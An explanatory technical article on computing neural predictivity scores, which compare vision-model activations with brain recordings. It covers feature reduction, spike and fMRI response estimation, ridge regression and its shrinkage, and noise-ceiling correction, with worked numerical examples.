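# Neural predictivity scores for vision models: cross-validated ridge regression and noise-corrected correlation

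## What a neural predictivity score is and how it is computed

Neural predictivity measures how well the internal activity of an artificial neural network predicts a brain's responses to the same images. Researchers use it to compare vision models (networks that take images or video as input) with the visual cortex of humans and monkeys. They record a person's or animal's responses to a set of images and run the same images through the model. They fit a linear map from the model's activity to the brain's on most of the images, then use it to predict responses to the rest. Finally, they correlate the predictions with the measured responses and divide the result by an estimate of the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as the noise permits, and a score of 0 means they are uncorrelated with the responses.

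### Brain responses and model activations

Most human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygenation that lag neural activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. A voxel 1.8 mm on a side, a fine resolution for fMRI, contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its response to an image is one number that reflects their pooled activity.

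Monkey data usually come from electrodes implanted in the cortex, which pick up the electrical spikes of nearby cells. Sometimes an analyst can assign the spikes to one cell, which gives a single-neuron recording. More often the analyst keeps the pooled signal from several cells, called multi-unit activity. The response to an image is the average activity in a short window after the image appears. Electrodes have much finer spatial and temporal resolution than fMRI, but they cover only a few small sites.

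A target is a voxel, recording site or neuron whose responses researchers try to predict. Targets belong to areas of the visual cortex, where the first stage is V1, the primary visual cortex. The ventral stream, a pathway closely tied to object recognition, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT) in monkeys and to the high-level ventral areas in humans.

A vision model passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. A transformer with 768 units that splits an image into 1,024 patches produces 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 activations per layer for a single image. The activations for all images, often reduced to fewer dimensions, form the feature matrix X, with one row per image and one column per model unit or reduced dimension.

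### Correlation, R² and the correction for noise

Suppose a target's measured responses to *n* held-out images are *y*₁ … *y*ₙ, with mean ȳ, and the fitted map predicts *p*₁ … *p*ₙ, with mean p̄. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2\,\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

and R², the share of response variance that the predictions explain, is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

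Suppose five images have measured responses 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and predictions 1, 0, 2, 4, 3. The correlation is 8/10 = 0.8, and R² is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Doubling each prediction's distance from the mean gives 0, −2, 2, 6, 4. The correlation is still 0.8, because it doesn't depend on the predictions' mean or scale. R² falls to 1 − 18/10 = −0.8, which is worse than predicting the mean response for every image.

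Neither number can be perfect on real recordings, because a brain does not respond identically to the same picture twice. Experimenters show some images repeatedly so they can estimate reliability, the share of variance in the averaged response that would recur if they showed the images again. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues report in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that this share is 36% for a typical visual-cortex voxel in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large human fMRI collection. They call the 36% itself the "noise ceiling", but the ceiling for a score built on correlations is its square root, 0.60. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.45 with such a voxel's responses gets a noise-corrected correlation of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

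### One recipe from start to finish

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained BabyZWM, a network, on 868 hours of head-camera video from young children. Given one video frame and a tenth of the patches of a later one, the network learns to fill in the rest. The study mainly covers the network's abilities, such as estimating depth and separating objects, but it also tests whether the activations resemble those of the visual cortex, using a method typical of current practice.

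The calculation starts with features from every other layer. The smaller version of the network has 24 layers, so there are 12 feature matrices, and each goes through the remaining steps separately.

Aw and colleagues divide the images into ten outer folds, fit the map on nine and predict the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been held out once. Every image therefore gets a prediction from a map fitted without it. With 10,000 images, each map would be fitted on 9,000 and tested on the other 1,000.

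The map is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps a model with thousands of features from fitting noise, and a number, α, sets its strength. Aw and colleagues use a standard routine, RidgeCV, to try 21 values of α and choose one separately for each target (a voxel or recording site), so that a noisy target can have a stronger penalty than a clean one. Each target requires 12 layers × 10 folds × 21 values of α = 2,520 combinations, and a dataset has thousands of targets.

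Last, they correlate the predictions with the measurements and correct for noise. For the human data, they estimate the noise ceiling with the reliability method of Allen and colleagues. For the monkey data, they use split-half correlations, which compare the average response over one half of the repeats with the average over the other half. The published table gives the best layer's score for each model and brain area.

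BabyZWM's smaller version scores 1.04 in human V1 and 0.99 in the high-level ventral areas. In the monkeys, it scores 0.94 in V1, 0.91 in V4 and 0.88 in IT. A score can exceed 1 because the ceiling is an estimate, and Aw and colleagues warn that errors in it increasingly dominate such scores. The gaps between models are often small. Averaged over the higher visual areas, BabyZWM scores 0.97 and Baby V-JEPA2, a rival architecture trained on the same children's video, scores 0.96. A choice made early in the calculation, such as how to estimate the ceiling, could plausibly reverse a difference of 0.01.

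### The recordings behind the scores

Much of this work uses data from four collections of recordings. Their designs differ most in whether they use a limited number of presentations to show many different images or to repeat a few.

| Dataset | Subjects | Signal | Different images | Presentations of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) | 8 people | fMRI at 7 tesla, 1.8 mm voxels | 9,000–10,000 per person | up to 3 |
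| THINGS-fMRI | 3 people | fMRI at 3 tesla | 8,640 for fitting, 100 for testing | 1 and 12 |
| THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD) | 2 macaques | multi-unit activity in V1, V4, IT | 22,248 for fitting, 100 for testing | 1 and 30 |
| Brain-Score V4 and IT data | 2 macaques | multi-unit activity, 88 V4 and 168 IT sites | 2,560 | dozens |

NSD is the usual choice for human vision. Its design called for 73,000 photographs of everyday scenes, with 9,000 shown only to each of eight people and 1,000 shown to all of them. The subjects were scanned in 30 to 40 sessions over a year and pressed a button to report whether they had seen each picture before. Only four of them completed all 40 sessions, so the total fell to 70,566 images. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* reports that all eight people saw only 515 of the 1,000 shared images the full three times. Allen and colleagues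 chose the eight by scanning 14 candidates and keeping those with the best data, so the reliability of 36% is probably higher than other volunteers would give.

Two scores "on NSD" can be computed from quite different amounts of data. *BBScore*, a software package for computing such scores that Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari (2026) presented to a Stanford class, uses about 1,000 shared images and four of the subjects. A researcher who fits each person's full set has up to ten times as many images.

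THINGS-fMRI and TVSD both take their pictures from THINGS, a database of object photographs sorted by concept, and both have a large fitting set shown once and a small test set shown many times. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released THINGS-fMRI in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. Its fitting set has 12 pictures for each of 720 concepts, and subjects saw each picture for half a second, followed by four seconds with no picture, according to *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*. The TVSD fitting set covers 1,854 concepts with 12 pictures each, or 22,248 in total. The monkeys saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, according to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*. Any TVSD ceiling computed from repeats must use the 100 test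 images, because the monkeys saw the others only once.

Descriptions of TVSD contradict one another on some basic points. The abstract of *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, by Papale, Wang and colleagues, reports more than 25,000 images, but that figure appears to count presentations, since 22,248 + 100 × 30 = 25,248. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) gives 1,024 electrodes in total, whereas Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari list 1,024 for each monkey. The second figure must be right, because *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) keeps 606 reliable sites in one animal and 749 in the other, which add up to more than 1,024.

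Each target in TVSD is the activity of a small group of neighbouring cells, not a single neuron. In the notes that accompany the files of *THINGS Ventral stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD)*, Papale, Wang and colleagues describe the responses as multi-unit activity, with one row per electrode. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari also list the signal as multi-unit, and *Extremely coarse learning objectives* states that each channel is "a multiunit site, not an isolated neuron". Aw and colleagues call TVSD "single-neuron electrophysiology", a label the released data do not support, and argue that it confirms their fMRI findings at single-neuron resolution. The score is computed the same way for both kinds of signal, but a high score on TVSD is not evidence that a model predicts individual neurons.

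The older monkey data in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the primate visual system, are described just as loosely. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) refers to fitting each "neuron", while *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* describes the 168 IT recordings as multi-unit. The monkeys saw each image for 100 milliseconds. The images are artificial, with single objects pasted at random onto natural backgrounds. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* also describes recordings from 168 IT sites, with 47 presentations of every image. Averaging over that many presentations leaves little noise, but the images cover a narrow range.

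### How the method developed

The method grew out of encoding models in fMRI research, which predict each voxel's activity from a description of what the subject saw or heard. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) traces two decades of such work on pictures, films, music and stories. The description often came from a researcher's hypothesis. For a film, it might be the amount of motion in each part of the screen or the categories of the objects in view. If the description predicted a voxel's responses to new material, the researcher could conclude that the voxel carried some of the same information.

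Neural networks learn image features, so researchers did not have to design them by hand. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks optimised for object recognition predicted responses in the higher visual cortex of monkeys. A year later Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven used deep networks to trace a gradient of increasing complexity along the human ventral stream.

Brain-Score uses this comparison to rank models. In the 2019 version, Kubilius and colleagues reduced each layer's activations to 1,000 dimensions and then applied partial least squares, which finds a few combinations of features (here 25) that vary most closely with the responses and regresses only on those. They used ten-fold cross-validation, as Aw and colleagues did later, and scored each area by the median correlation across recording sites. They do not describe dividing the neural score by a noise ceiling,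 so their scores are not on the same scale as those for BabyZWM.

Ridge regression keeps every feature and shrinks the weights. It was already standard for voxelwise encoding models, where Dupré la Tour and colleagues use it to limit overfitting. It has since become common for comparing networks with brains. BBScore offers 21 metrics, including partial least squares, and uses ridge regression with a noise correction by default.

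Representational similarity analysis, another item on that list, measures how dissimilar each pair of images is in the model's activations, does the same for the brain responses, and correlates the two sets of dissimilarities. It fits no map from features to responses and usually keeps the features' existing weights, whereas neural predictivity measures how well the features predict the responses after reweighting.

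## Turning images into model features and recordings into response values

To fit a map from a model to a brain, researchers need two tables whose rows refer to the same images. One is the feature matrix, X, and the other contains the responses, with one column per target. A model layer usually produces more numbers per image than a regression can easily handle, so researchers reduce its output to fewer numbers. A recording varies over time, so they reduce it to one number per image and target. Both steps discard information that the regression cannot recover.

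### Choosing the activations

A layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of maps, called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. It usually adds a class token, which combines information from the whole image.

The table gives the feature counts for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, when the input is 224 × 224 pixels.

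| Layer | Positions × channels | All activations | Averaged to a 4×4 grid | Averaged over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 4,096 | 256 |
| ResNet-50, stage 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 8,192 | 512 |
| ResNet-50, stage 3 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| ResNet-50, stage 4 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 32,768 | 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16, any block | 197 × 768 | 151,296 | 12,288 (patches only) | 768 |

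Studies differ in how they choose model layers. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) uses every layer of a vision transformer and several depths of ResNet-50, then reports the best layer for each voxel. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) fixes one layer per brain area before running the analysis. Reporting the best layer gives a model more chances to score well, and it inflates the score if that layer is chosen using the test images.

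### Four ways to build the feature matrix

The simplest option is flattening, which lays out every activation in one long row. It discards nothing but takes a lot of storage. For 10,000 images, the first stage of ResNet-50 fills about 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and a study may need a dozen such layers.

Spatial pooling replaces the activations in a region with their average or maximum. Averaging each channel over the whole image (a 1×1 grid) preserves how much of the channel's pattern the image contains, but not where it is. A finer grid also preserves coarse position, losing only the position within each cell. *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* (2026) takes five layers of VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and averages each down to a 7×16 grid. It omits the network's last layers because they have no spatial layout.

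Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the images differ most in the model's activations, and describes each image by its position along those directions. If five components account for 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the variance, a 99% threshold keeps the first four. Bavaresco and colleagues use this threshold. Their 906 images can differ along at most 905 directions, so no layer gives them more than 905 features. If they kept every component, PCA would only rotate the axes, which doesn't change ridge regression's predictions. The 99% threshold removes the directions in which the images vary least, but a voxel's response could still depend on one of them. Because the components depend on the images, researchers should compute them from the fitting images alone.

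Sparse random projection avoids that dependence. It multiplies the flattened features by a random matrix R that consists mostly of zeros. With *D* original features, the usual recipe leaves about one entry in √*D* non-zero, so for the first stage of ResNet-50 each new feature is a signed sum of about 896 activations, drawn from random channels and positions. A mathematical result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, gives the number of new features that preserves the distances between images. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) uses it in this form, for *n* images and an allowed error ε in the squared distances:

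$$p \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}$$

With ε = 0.1, the denominator is 0.00467. For 3,000 images, the formula gives 4 × 8.006 / 0.00467 ≈ 6,862, the number of projections in *System identification of neural systems* (2023). For 10,000 images, it gives 7,894. The result does not depend on the original number of features, so with 10,000 images the first and last stages of ResNet-50 are both reduced to 7,894 features. Averaging the ViT-B/16 tokens over all positions leaves only 768 features, which need no projection.

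Random projection mixes positions together without averaging them away, so two images with the same object on opposite sides stay about as far apart as they were, whereas a 1×1 pool can make them nearly identical. The projection slightly distorts every distance, and the resulting features no longer correspond to anything in particular. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) cites earlier work in which skipping the projection and fitting the full flattened maps did not substantially reduce accuracy. The projection is therefore largely optional and mainly saves computation.

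Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, shrink the features much further to compare 162 models on equal terms. They take each model's penultimate-layer activations for 22,248 THINGS images and give every pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1 that falls as the distance between their activations grows. They then fit a matrix W, with one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries, so that WWᵀ is as close as possible to the similarity matrix. The 50 columns replace the model's features in a ridge regression onto IT responses.

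Many of these dimensions are easy to interpret. Some have high values for animals or food, and others for images that share a colour or texture. But 50 dimensions cannot hold all the information in a layer with thousands of units, so a low score might mean that the factorisation lost relevant information that the model had. Mahner and colleagues also tried 10, 30, 100 and 200 dimensions, and their main results held. This supports their comparison between models, but their scores are still not comparable with scores from full layers.

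| Study | Activations | Reduction | Features per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leutenegger | first block of a small convolutional network | average pooling, 1×1 to 8×8 grid | 32 to 2,048 |
| Bavaresco and colleagues | every transformer layer, several ResNet-50 depths | PCA to 99% of variance | at most 905 |
| *System identification of neural systems* | every layer | sparse random projection | 6,862 |
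| Mahner and colleagues | penultimate layer | factorised similarity matrix | 50 |

Many pipelines then standardise each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, because ridge regression penalises features with small values more heavily. Leutenegger computes the means and variances from the fitting images only.

### What pooling removes in early visual areas

Position matters most in the early visual areas. *Vision* (2025) describes a V1 neuron's receptive field, the part of the scene to which it responds, as typically no larger than a small coin held at arm's length. Neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring spots, and together they cover the whole visual field. A voxel in V1 therefore responds to one small part of the picture. If the features describe only the picture as a whole, the regression cannot isolate that part.

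Leutenegger measured the effect of pooling on THINGS-fMRI data, using 720 images that three people each saw once. The model was a small convolutional network trained on 32-pixel images. Leutenegger pooled each of the 32 channels in its first block to grids of four sizes, then used ridge regression to predict V1 responses. The scores are median correlations over reliable voxels, not corrected for noise. The baseline uses only the brightness and local contrast in each cell of the same grid.

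| Grid | Network features | Trained network | Brightness-and-contrast features | Brightness-and-contrast baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 32 | 0.064 | 2 | 0.081 |
| 2×2 | 128 | 0.070 | 8 | 0.087 |
| 4×4 | 512 | 0.086 | 32 | 0.106 |
| 8×8 | 2,048 | 0.088 | 128 | 0.111 |

The trained network's score rises by more than a third from the coarsest grid to the finest. A finer grid also supplies more features, which alone could raise the score, so Leutenegger ran a control that shuffled the grid cells differently for each image. This keeps the number of features and the values in each channel but destroys their positions. At 4×4 and 8×8, the intact grid beat the shuffled one in all three subjects, so position carries information about V1. The control covered only one training run of each network, and the scores are low throughout, partly because each response comes from a single noisy presentation.

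Pooling also affects comparisons between models. The same network with random, untrained weights scored about 0.04 at every grid size, so its deficit relative to the trained network grew from 0.021 at 1×1 to 0.045 at 8×8. On NSD, it grew about fourfold, from 0.017 to 0.070. A researcher who averaged over the whole image would conclude that training hardly matters for V1, even though an 8×8 grid gives a much larger gap in the same recordings.

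A model that averages over space can lose its map of the visual field. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested TRIBE v2, a network that predicts fMRI responses from video, sound and text and averages its video features over space before the final stage. In the human brain, left V1 responds to the right half of the visual field and vice versa. Strawa showed the network flickering checkerboards on one side at a time and measured how much stronger each hemisphere's predicted V1 response was to the opposite side. The difference was 0.048 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The same test gave 2.73 for a stand-in model with a built-in map, so the test could have detected a map in TRIBE v2 if there had been one.

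The network did predict motion responses in the right place. Of the 1% of cortical points most selective for motion, 22% fell in MT+, a motion area that covers 0.42% of the cortex. Recognising that something moves does not require knowing where it is. Spatial pooling is the likely cause of the missing visual map, but other features of the network or its training might have contributed. Strawa did not test a version of TRIBE v2 without this pooling, and the network also lacked the map of sound frequencies found in the auditory cortex, although its audio features do not go through the same pooling.

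### From spikes to one number

Researchers must choose a time window over which to average electrode recordings. Kubilius and colleagues use 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appears, because signals take time to travel from the eye to V4 and IT. If a site fires at 12, 48, 81, 95, 103, 128, 150, 166 and 190 milliseconds, six of the nine spikes fall in this 100-millisecond window, which gives a rate of 60 spikes per second.

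Averaging over the window discards the timing of activity within it. A site that fires early and one that fires late can get the same value, so a model can predict this value well without reproducing the timing. Kubilius and colleagues test timing separately by comparing when an object's category becomes decodable in the network and in IT. The choice of window also favours some areas over others, since V1 responds earlier than IT.

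### From an fMRI time series to one number

Extracting a response from fMRI takes more work, because the slow responses to successive pictures overlap. In THINGS-fMRI, for example, a new picture appears every 4.5 seconds, before the response to the last one has faded. A general linear model separates the overlapping responses. It treats the voxel's signal at time *t* as a sum of identical curves, one per picture, each with its own height:

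$$y(t)=\sum_i \beta_i\,h(t-t_i)+\text{drift}(t)+\text{noise}(t)$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the time picture *i* appeared, *h* is the haemodynamic response function (the typical shape of the blood-flow response), and βᵢ is the height, which is used as the voxel's response to that picture. Researchers often call these estimates "betas".

Suppose *h* takes the values 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 over five successive scans. Picture A appears at the first scan and picture B at the second, with true heights of 3 and 1. The recorded signal is then 0, 3, 7, 5, 1. Estimating B's height from the fourth scan, where its response should peak, gives 5 / 2 = 2.5 instead of 1, because A's response is still fading. Fitting both curves together recovers 3 and 1 exactly. Noise makes the estimates less certain, and the responses are harder to separate when the pictures appear closer together in time.

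Leutenegger and Bavaresco et al. use the same set of NSD estimates, which comes from a more elaborate version of this model. That version chooses the shape of *h* for each voxel, removes noise patterns that many voxels share, and stabilises the heights of overlapping responses with a ridge penalty separate from the one in the regression from features to responses.

Films and stories may have no separate pictures whose responses a researcher could estimate, so Dupré la Tour and colleagues predict the time series directly. They copy the features several times, shift each copy by a different delay, and fit a weight for every feature at every delay. Each voxel can then have its own response shape, but the number of columns grows with the number of delays. For example, 768 features at four delays produce 3,072 columns.

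### Averaging repeats and normalising sessions

Averaging the response estimates from repeated presentations of an image reduces noise. If the noise is independent between presentations, its standard deviation falls with the square root of their number, to 58% with 3 presentations, 29% with 12, and 18% with 30. In Leutenegger's NSD analysis, correlating each person's pattern of dissimilarities between images in V1 with that of the other subjects gave 0.27 for single presentations and 0.52 for averages of three. The images in the large fitting sets of THINGS-fMRI and TVSD appeared only once, so averaging across presentations can't reduce the noise in their responses.

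Recordings made on different days also differ for reasons unrelated to the images. Electrodes shift, and the fMRI signal changes from one session to the next. Researchers commonly correct for this by z-scoring each target within each session, which means subtracting its mean response in that session and dividing by its standard deviation. Mahner and colleagues use TVSD responses that were normalised this way for each electrode and recording day.

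Suppose a voxel responds 2, 4, 6 to three images in one session and 5, 7, 9 to the same images in the next, and a model predicts 1, 2, 3 both times. The predictions match the pattern within each session exactly, but their correlation with all six responses is only 0.74 because the model cannot predict the jump between sessions. After z-scoring within each session, the responses are −1.22, 0, 1.22 both times and the correlation is 1. Z-scoring within sessions assumes that the sessions contain comparable images. If one session contained most of the pictures that excite a voxel, subtracting its mean would remove a real difference, so experimenters should assign images to sessions at random.

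Normalisation can reverse a ranking of models in representational similarity analysis, which compares dissimilarities between images without fitting a map. Leutenegger found that an untrained network scored 0.116 higher than a trained one at V1 in NSD when the voxel responses were left unnormalised, but 0.012 lower after z-scoring within session. Both results held in all eight subjects. Without normalisation, every image's response contains the same average pattern across voxels, so the dissimilarities depend mainly on how strongly each image drives V1 as a whole. The untrained network's dissimilarities had more of this structure than the trained network's.

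Ridge regression with a correlation score avoids this problem because the average pattern is one constant per voxel. The regression's intercept absorbs it, and it doesn't affect the correlation. In Leutenegger's ridge analysis of NSD, the trained network led in every subject at every grid size tested. Subtracting each scanning run's mean barely changed its lead, which was 0.054 before and 0.055 after on a 4×4 grid. Shifts between sessions vary from image to image, so the intercept cannot absorb them, and a neural predictivity score still needs normalisation within sessions.

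## The ridge regression that maps features to responses

Fitting the map means choosing one weight for each feature so that the weighted sum of an image's features is close to the target's response. With *n* images and *p* features, the weights form a list *w* of length *p*, and the predictions are *Xw*. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between these predictions and the measured responses, *y*. This works well when there are far more images than features, which is rarely the case here. The third stage of ResNet-50 has 16,384 features even after averaging to a 4×4 grid, while a map for one NSD subject is fit on about 9,000 images.

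Suppose there are two images and three features. Image A has features (1, 0, 1) and a response of 4, and image B has features (0, 1, 1) and a response of 0. The weights (4, 0, 0) reproduce both responses exactly, and so do the weights (0, −4, 4). For a new image with features (1, 1, 0), the first set predicts 4 and the second predicts −4. Infinitely many other sets fit equally well, so least squares alone does not determine the weights.

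When many sets of weights fit the measured responses exactly, software often returns the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. This set still fits the noise, which makes up 64% of the variance in a typical NSD voxel, so the map fits more noise than signal.

### The ridge solution and its dual form

Ridge regression adds a cost for large weights:

$$\min_w\ \lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

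The first term is the sum of squared errors, the second is α times the sum of squared weights, and many texts write λ for α. Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution in closed form:

$$w=(X^\top X+\alpha I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

With more features than images, the *p* × *p* matrix XᵀX has no inverse. Adding α to its diagonal raises all its eigenvalues by α, so an inverse exists and the solution is unique. Numerical analysts call this method Tikhonov regularisation, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Researchers usually leave the intercept unpenalised by subtracting the fitting images' means from the features and responses and adding the mean response back to the predictions.

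With α = 1 and no intercept, the weights in the example are (1.5, −0.5, 1). The predicted responses are 2.5 for image A (measured 4), 0.5 for image B (measured 0), and 1 for the new image.

The flattened first stage of ResNet-50 has 802,816 features, so XᵀX would fill about 2.6 terabytes at four bytes per number. The dual form avoids building it. As Hastie (2020) shows in *Ridge Regularization*, the ridge weights are always a weighted sum of the rows of X, which means that *w* = Xᵀ*a* for some list *a* with one entry per image:

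$$a=(XX^\top+\alpha I)^{-1}y$$

The matrix XXᵀ has one row and one column per image, so for 9,000 images it takes up 324 megabytes, however many features the layer has. Its entries are the inner products between pairs of images. The prediction for a new image is the sum of its inner products with the fitting images, weighted by *a*. In the example, *a* = (1.5, −0.5) and the new image has an inner product of 1 with both A and B, so the prediction is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, as before.

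Neither matrix depends on the responses, so a program can do the slow step once and reuse the result for every target. *LaVCa* (Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi, 2025), a study of what individual voxels respond to, fitted ridge maps from 512 features for one NSD subject in about seven seconds.

### How much ridge shrinks each direction

The singular value decomposition (SVD) of the feature matrix, X = UDVᵀ, shows what the penalty does. It splits X into separate directions. Direction *j* has a combination of features *v*ⱼ, a pattern of values across the fitting images *u*ⱼ, and a size *d*ⱼ. If the features have mean 0, these directions are the principal components, and *d*ⱼ² is the sum of the images' squared positions along component *j*.

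Because V and U have perpendicular columns of length 1, XᵀX equals VD²Vᵀ and Xᵀy equals VDUᵀy. Substituting both into the closed form gives the weights, a result that *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) also derives:

$$w=\sum_j \frac{d_j}{d_j^2+\alpha}\,(u_j^\top y)\,v_j$$

Multiplying by X gives the predictions for the fitting images:

$$Xw=\sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\alpha}\,(u_j^\top y)\,u_j$$

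With α = 0, every fraction in the second formula is 1, and ridge regression reduces to least squares. With α above 0, it multiplies the least-squares fit along each direction by the shrinkage factor, *d*²/(*d*² + α). The table shows this for three directions, assuming α = 10 and *u*ⱼᵀ*y* = 5 for each.

| *d*² | Shrinkage factor | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
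| 10 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 5.00 | 0.45 |

Least squares divides by *d*, so it gives the largest weight to the direction in which the images differ least. Noise in the responses is divided by *d* too, so the same amount of noise causes ten times as much error in the third weight as in the first. Ridge regression barely changes the first weight and shrinks the third almost to zero.

The sum of the shrinkage factors is the effective degrees of freedom, which Rokem and Kay (2020) describe in *Fractional ridge regression*. Here it is 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.5, so the map is about as flexible as an unpenalised regression on one and a half features. Lowering α to 1 raises the sum to 2.4, and raising α to 100 lowers it to 0.6. When features outnumber images, least squares has as many degrees of freedom as there are images, so it can reproduce every response.

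### The penalty as a ratio of variances

Ridge regression also follows from a Bayesian assumption about the weights. Suppose each response equals the weighted sum of features plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and that before seeing any data, one expects every weight to come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The most probable weights given the data then minimise

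$$\frac{\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\tau^2}$$

Multiplying by σ² turns this into the ridge objective with α = σ²/τ². *Regularized Brain Reading with Shrinkage and Smoothing* (Wehbe, Ramdas et al., 2015) gives the prior variance as 1/α, which is correct only if the noise variance is 1.

If the noise variance σ² is 20 and the weight variance is 2, the best penalty α is 20/2 = 10. The expected squared error of a least-squares weight along a direction is σ²/*d*², which gives 0.2, 2 and 20 for the three directions above, or 22.2 in total. For ridge regression it is σ²/(*d*² + α), which gives 0.18, 1 and 1.82, or 3.0 in total. The ridge weights are biased towards zero, but they vary much less from one noisy dataset to the next, and here the reduction in variance is much larger than the added squared bias.

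This ratio is also why a noisy voxel needs a larger α than a clean one. Averaging three presentations with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a third, so the best α also falls to a third. Researchers don't know σ² and τ² in advance, so they choose α by testing candidate values on images left out of the fit.

Giving every weight the same prior variance also implies that a direction's expected contribution to the response is proportional to *d*². In the example, the first direction is expected to contribute 100/111, or 90%, of the signal. Ridge regression therefore works best when the response depends mainly on the directions in which the model's activations vary most. A model that contains the right information in a low-variance direction can still predict poorly.

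### Feature scaling changes the penalty

The ridge penalty depends on the units of each feature because it applies to the weights. If a feature is multiplied by 10, a weight one tenth as large gives the same predictions with a hundredth of the penalty. For example, with α = 10, a single feature whose squared values sum to 10 has a shrinkage factor of 0.50. Multiplying the feature by 10 raises the sum to 1,000 and the factor to 0.99. Least squares would make the same predictions in both cases.

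Standardising every feature to variance 1 removes arbitrary differences in scale, but it also assumes that rarely active units should be shrunk no more than frequently active ones. Suppose one unit is active in 1% of 9,000 images and another in half of them, each with a value of 1 when active and 0 otherwise. After centring, their sums of squares are 89 and 2,250. If the two are uncorrelated, ridge regression with α = 1,000 multiplies their least-squares weights by 0.08 and 0.69, so the rare unit contributes little to the predictions. Standardising raises both sums to 9,000 and both factors to 0.90. This improves predictions if the rare unit detects something the voxel responds to, such as a face, and worsens them if its activity is mostly irrelevant.

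Larsson and Wallin (2025) found in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* that the proportion of ones in binary features of this kind directly affects the fitted weights. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this effect in ridge regression but makes the weight estimates more variable. Neither scaling is correct in general, so a comparison should use the same one for every model. The voxelwise tutorial by Dupré la Tour and colleagues standardises each feature, whereas Matsuyama and colleagues scale each image's list of features to length 1.

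Standardising the components after PCA can remove the penalty's effect on the score. PCA alone leaves ridge regression's predictions unchanged, but standardising the components makes every *d*² equal to *n*, so every direction has the same factor, *n*/(*n* + α). Ridge regression then multiplies the least-squares predictions by a constant, which does not affect a correlation, so the score is the same as for least squares whatever α the researcher chooses. With nearly as many components as images, the regression then fits the noise.

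Values of α from different papers may not be comparable either, because some papers divide XᵀX by the number of images before adding the penalty. *Cross-trait prediction accuracy of high-dimensional ridge-type estimators in genome-wide association studies* (2019) uses this form. With 9,000 images, a penalty of 0.01 in this form corresponds to α = 90 here.

### Very large penalties

As α grows far beyond every *d*², all the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction approaches the mean response to the fitting images. R² therefore falls to zero, or slightly below it if the mean response to the held-out images is different. The correlation need not fall to zero, because it ignores the scale of the predictions.

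As α grows, the weights approach Xᵀy/α, so their relative sizes stop changing. *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* gives this limit as α*w* → Xᵀy. Each weight is then proportional to its feature's covariance with the response, with no adjustment for correlations between features.

The table continues the example with *d*² = 100, 10 and 1. It assumes noise-free responses, a true weight of 1 along every direction, and held-out images that vary along the directions in the same proportions.

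| α | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.96 |

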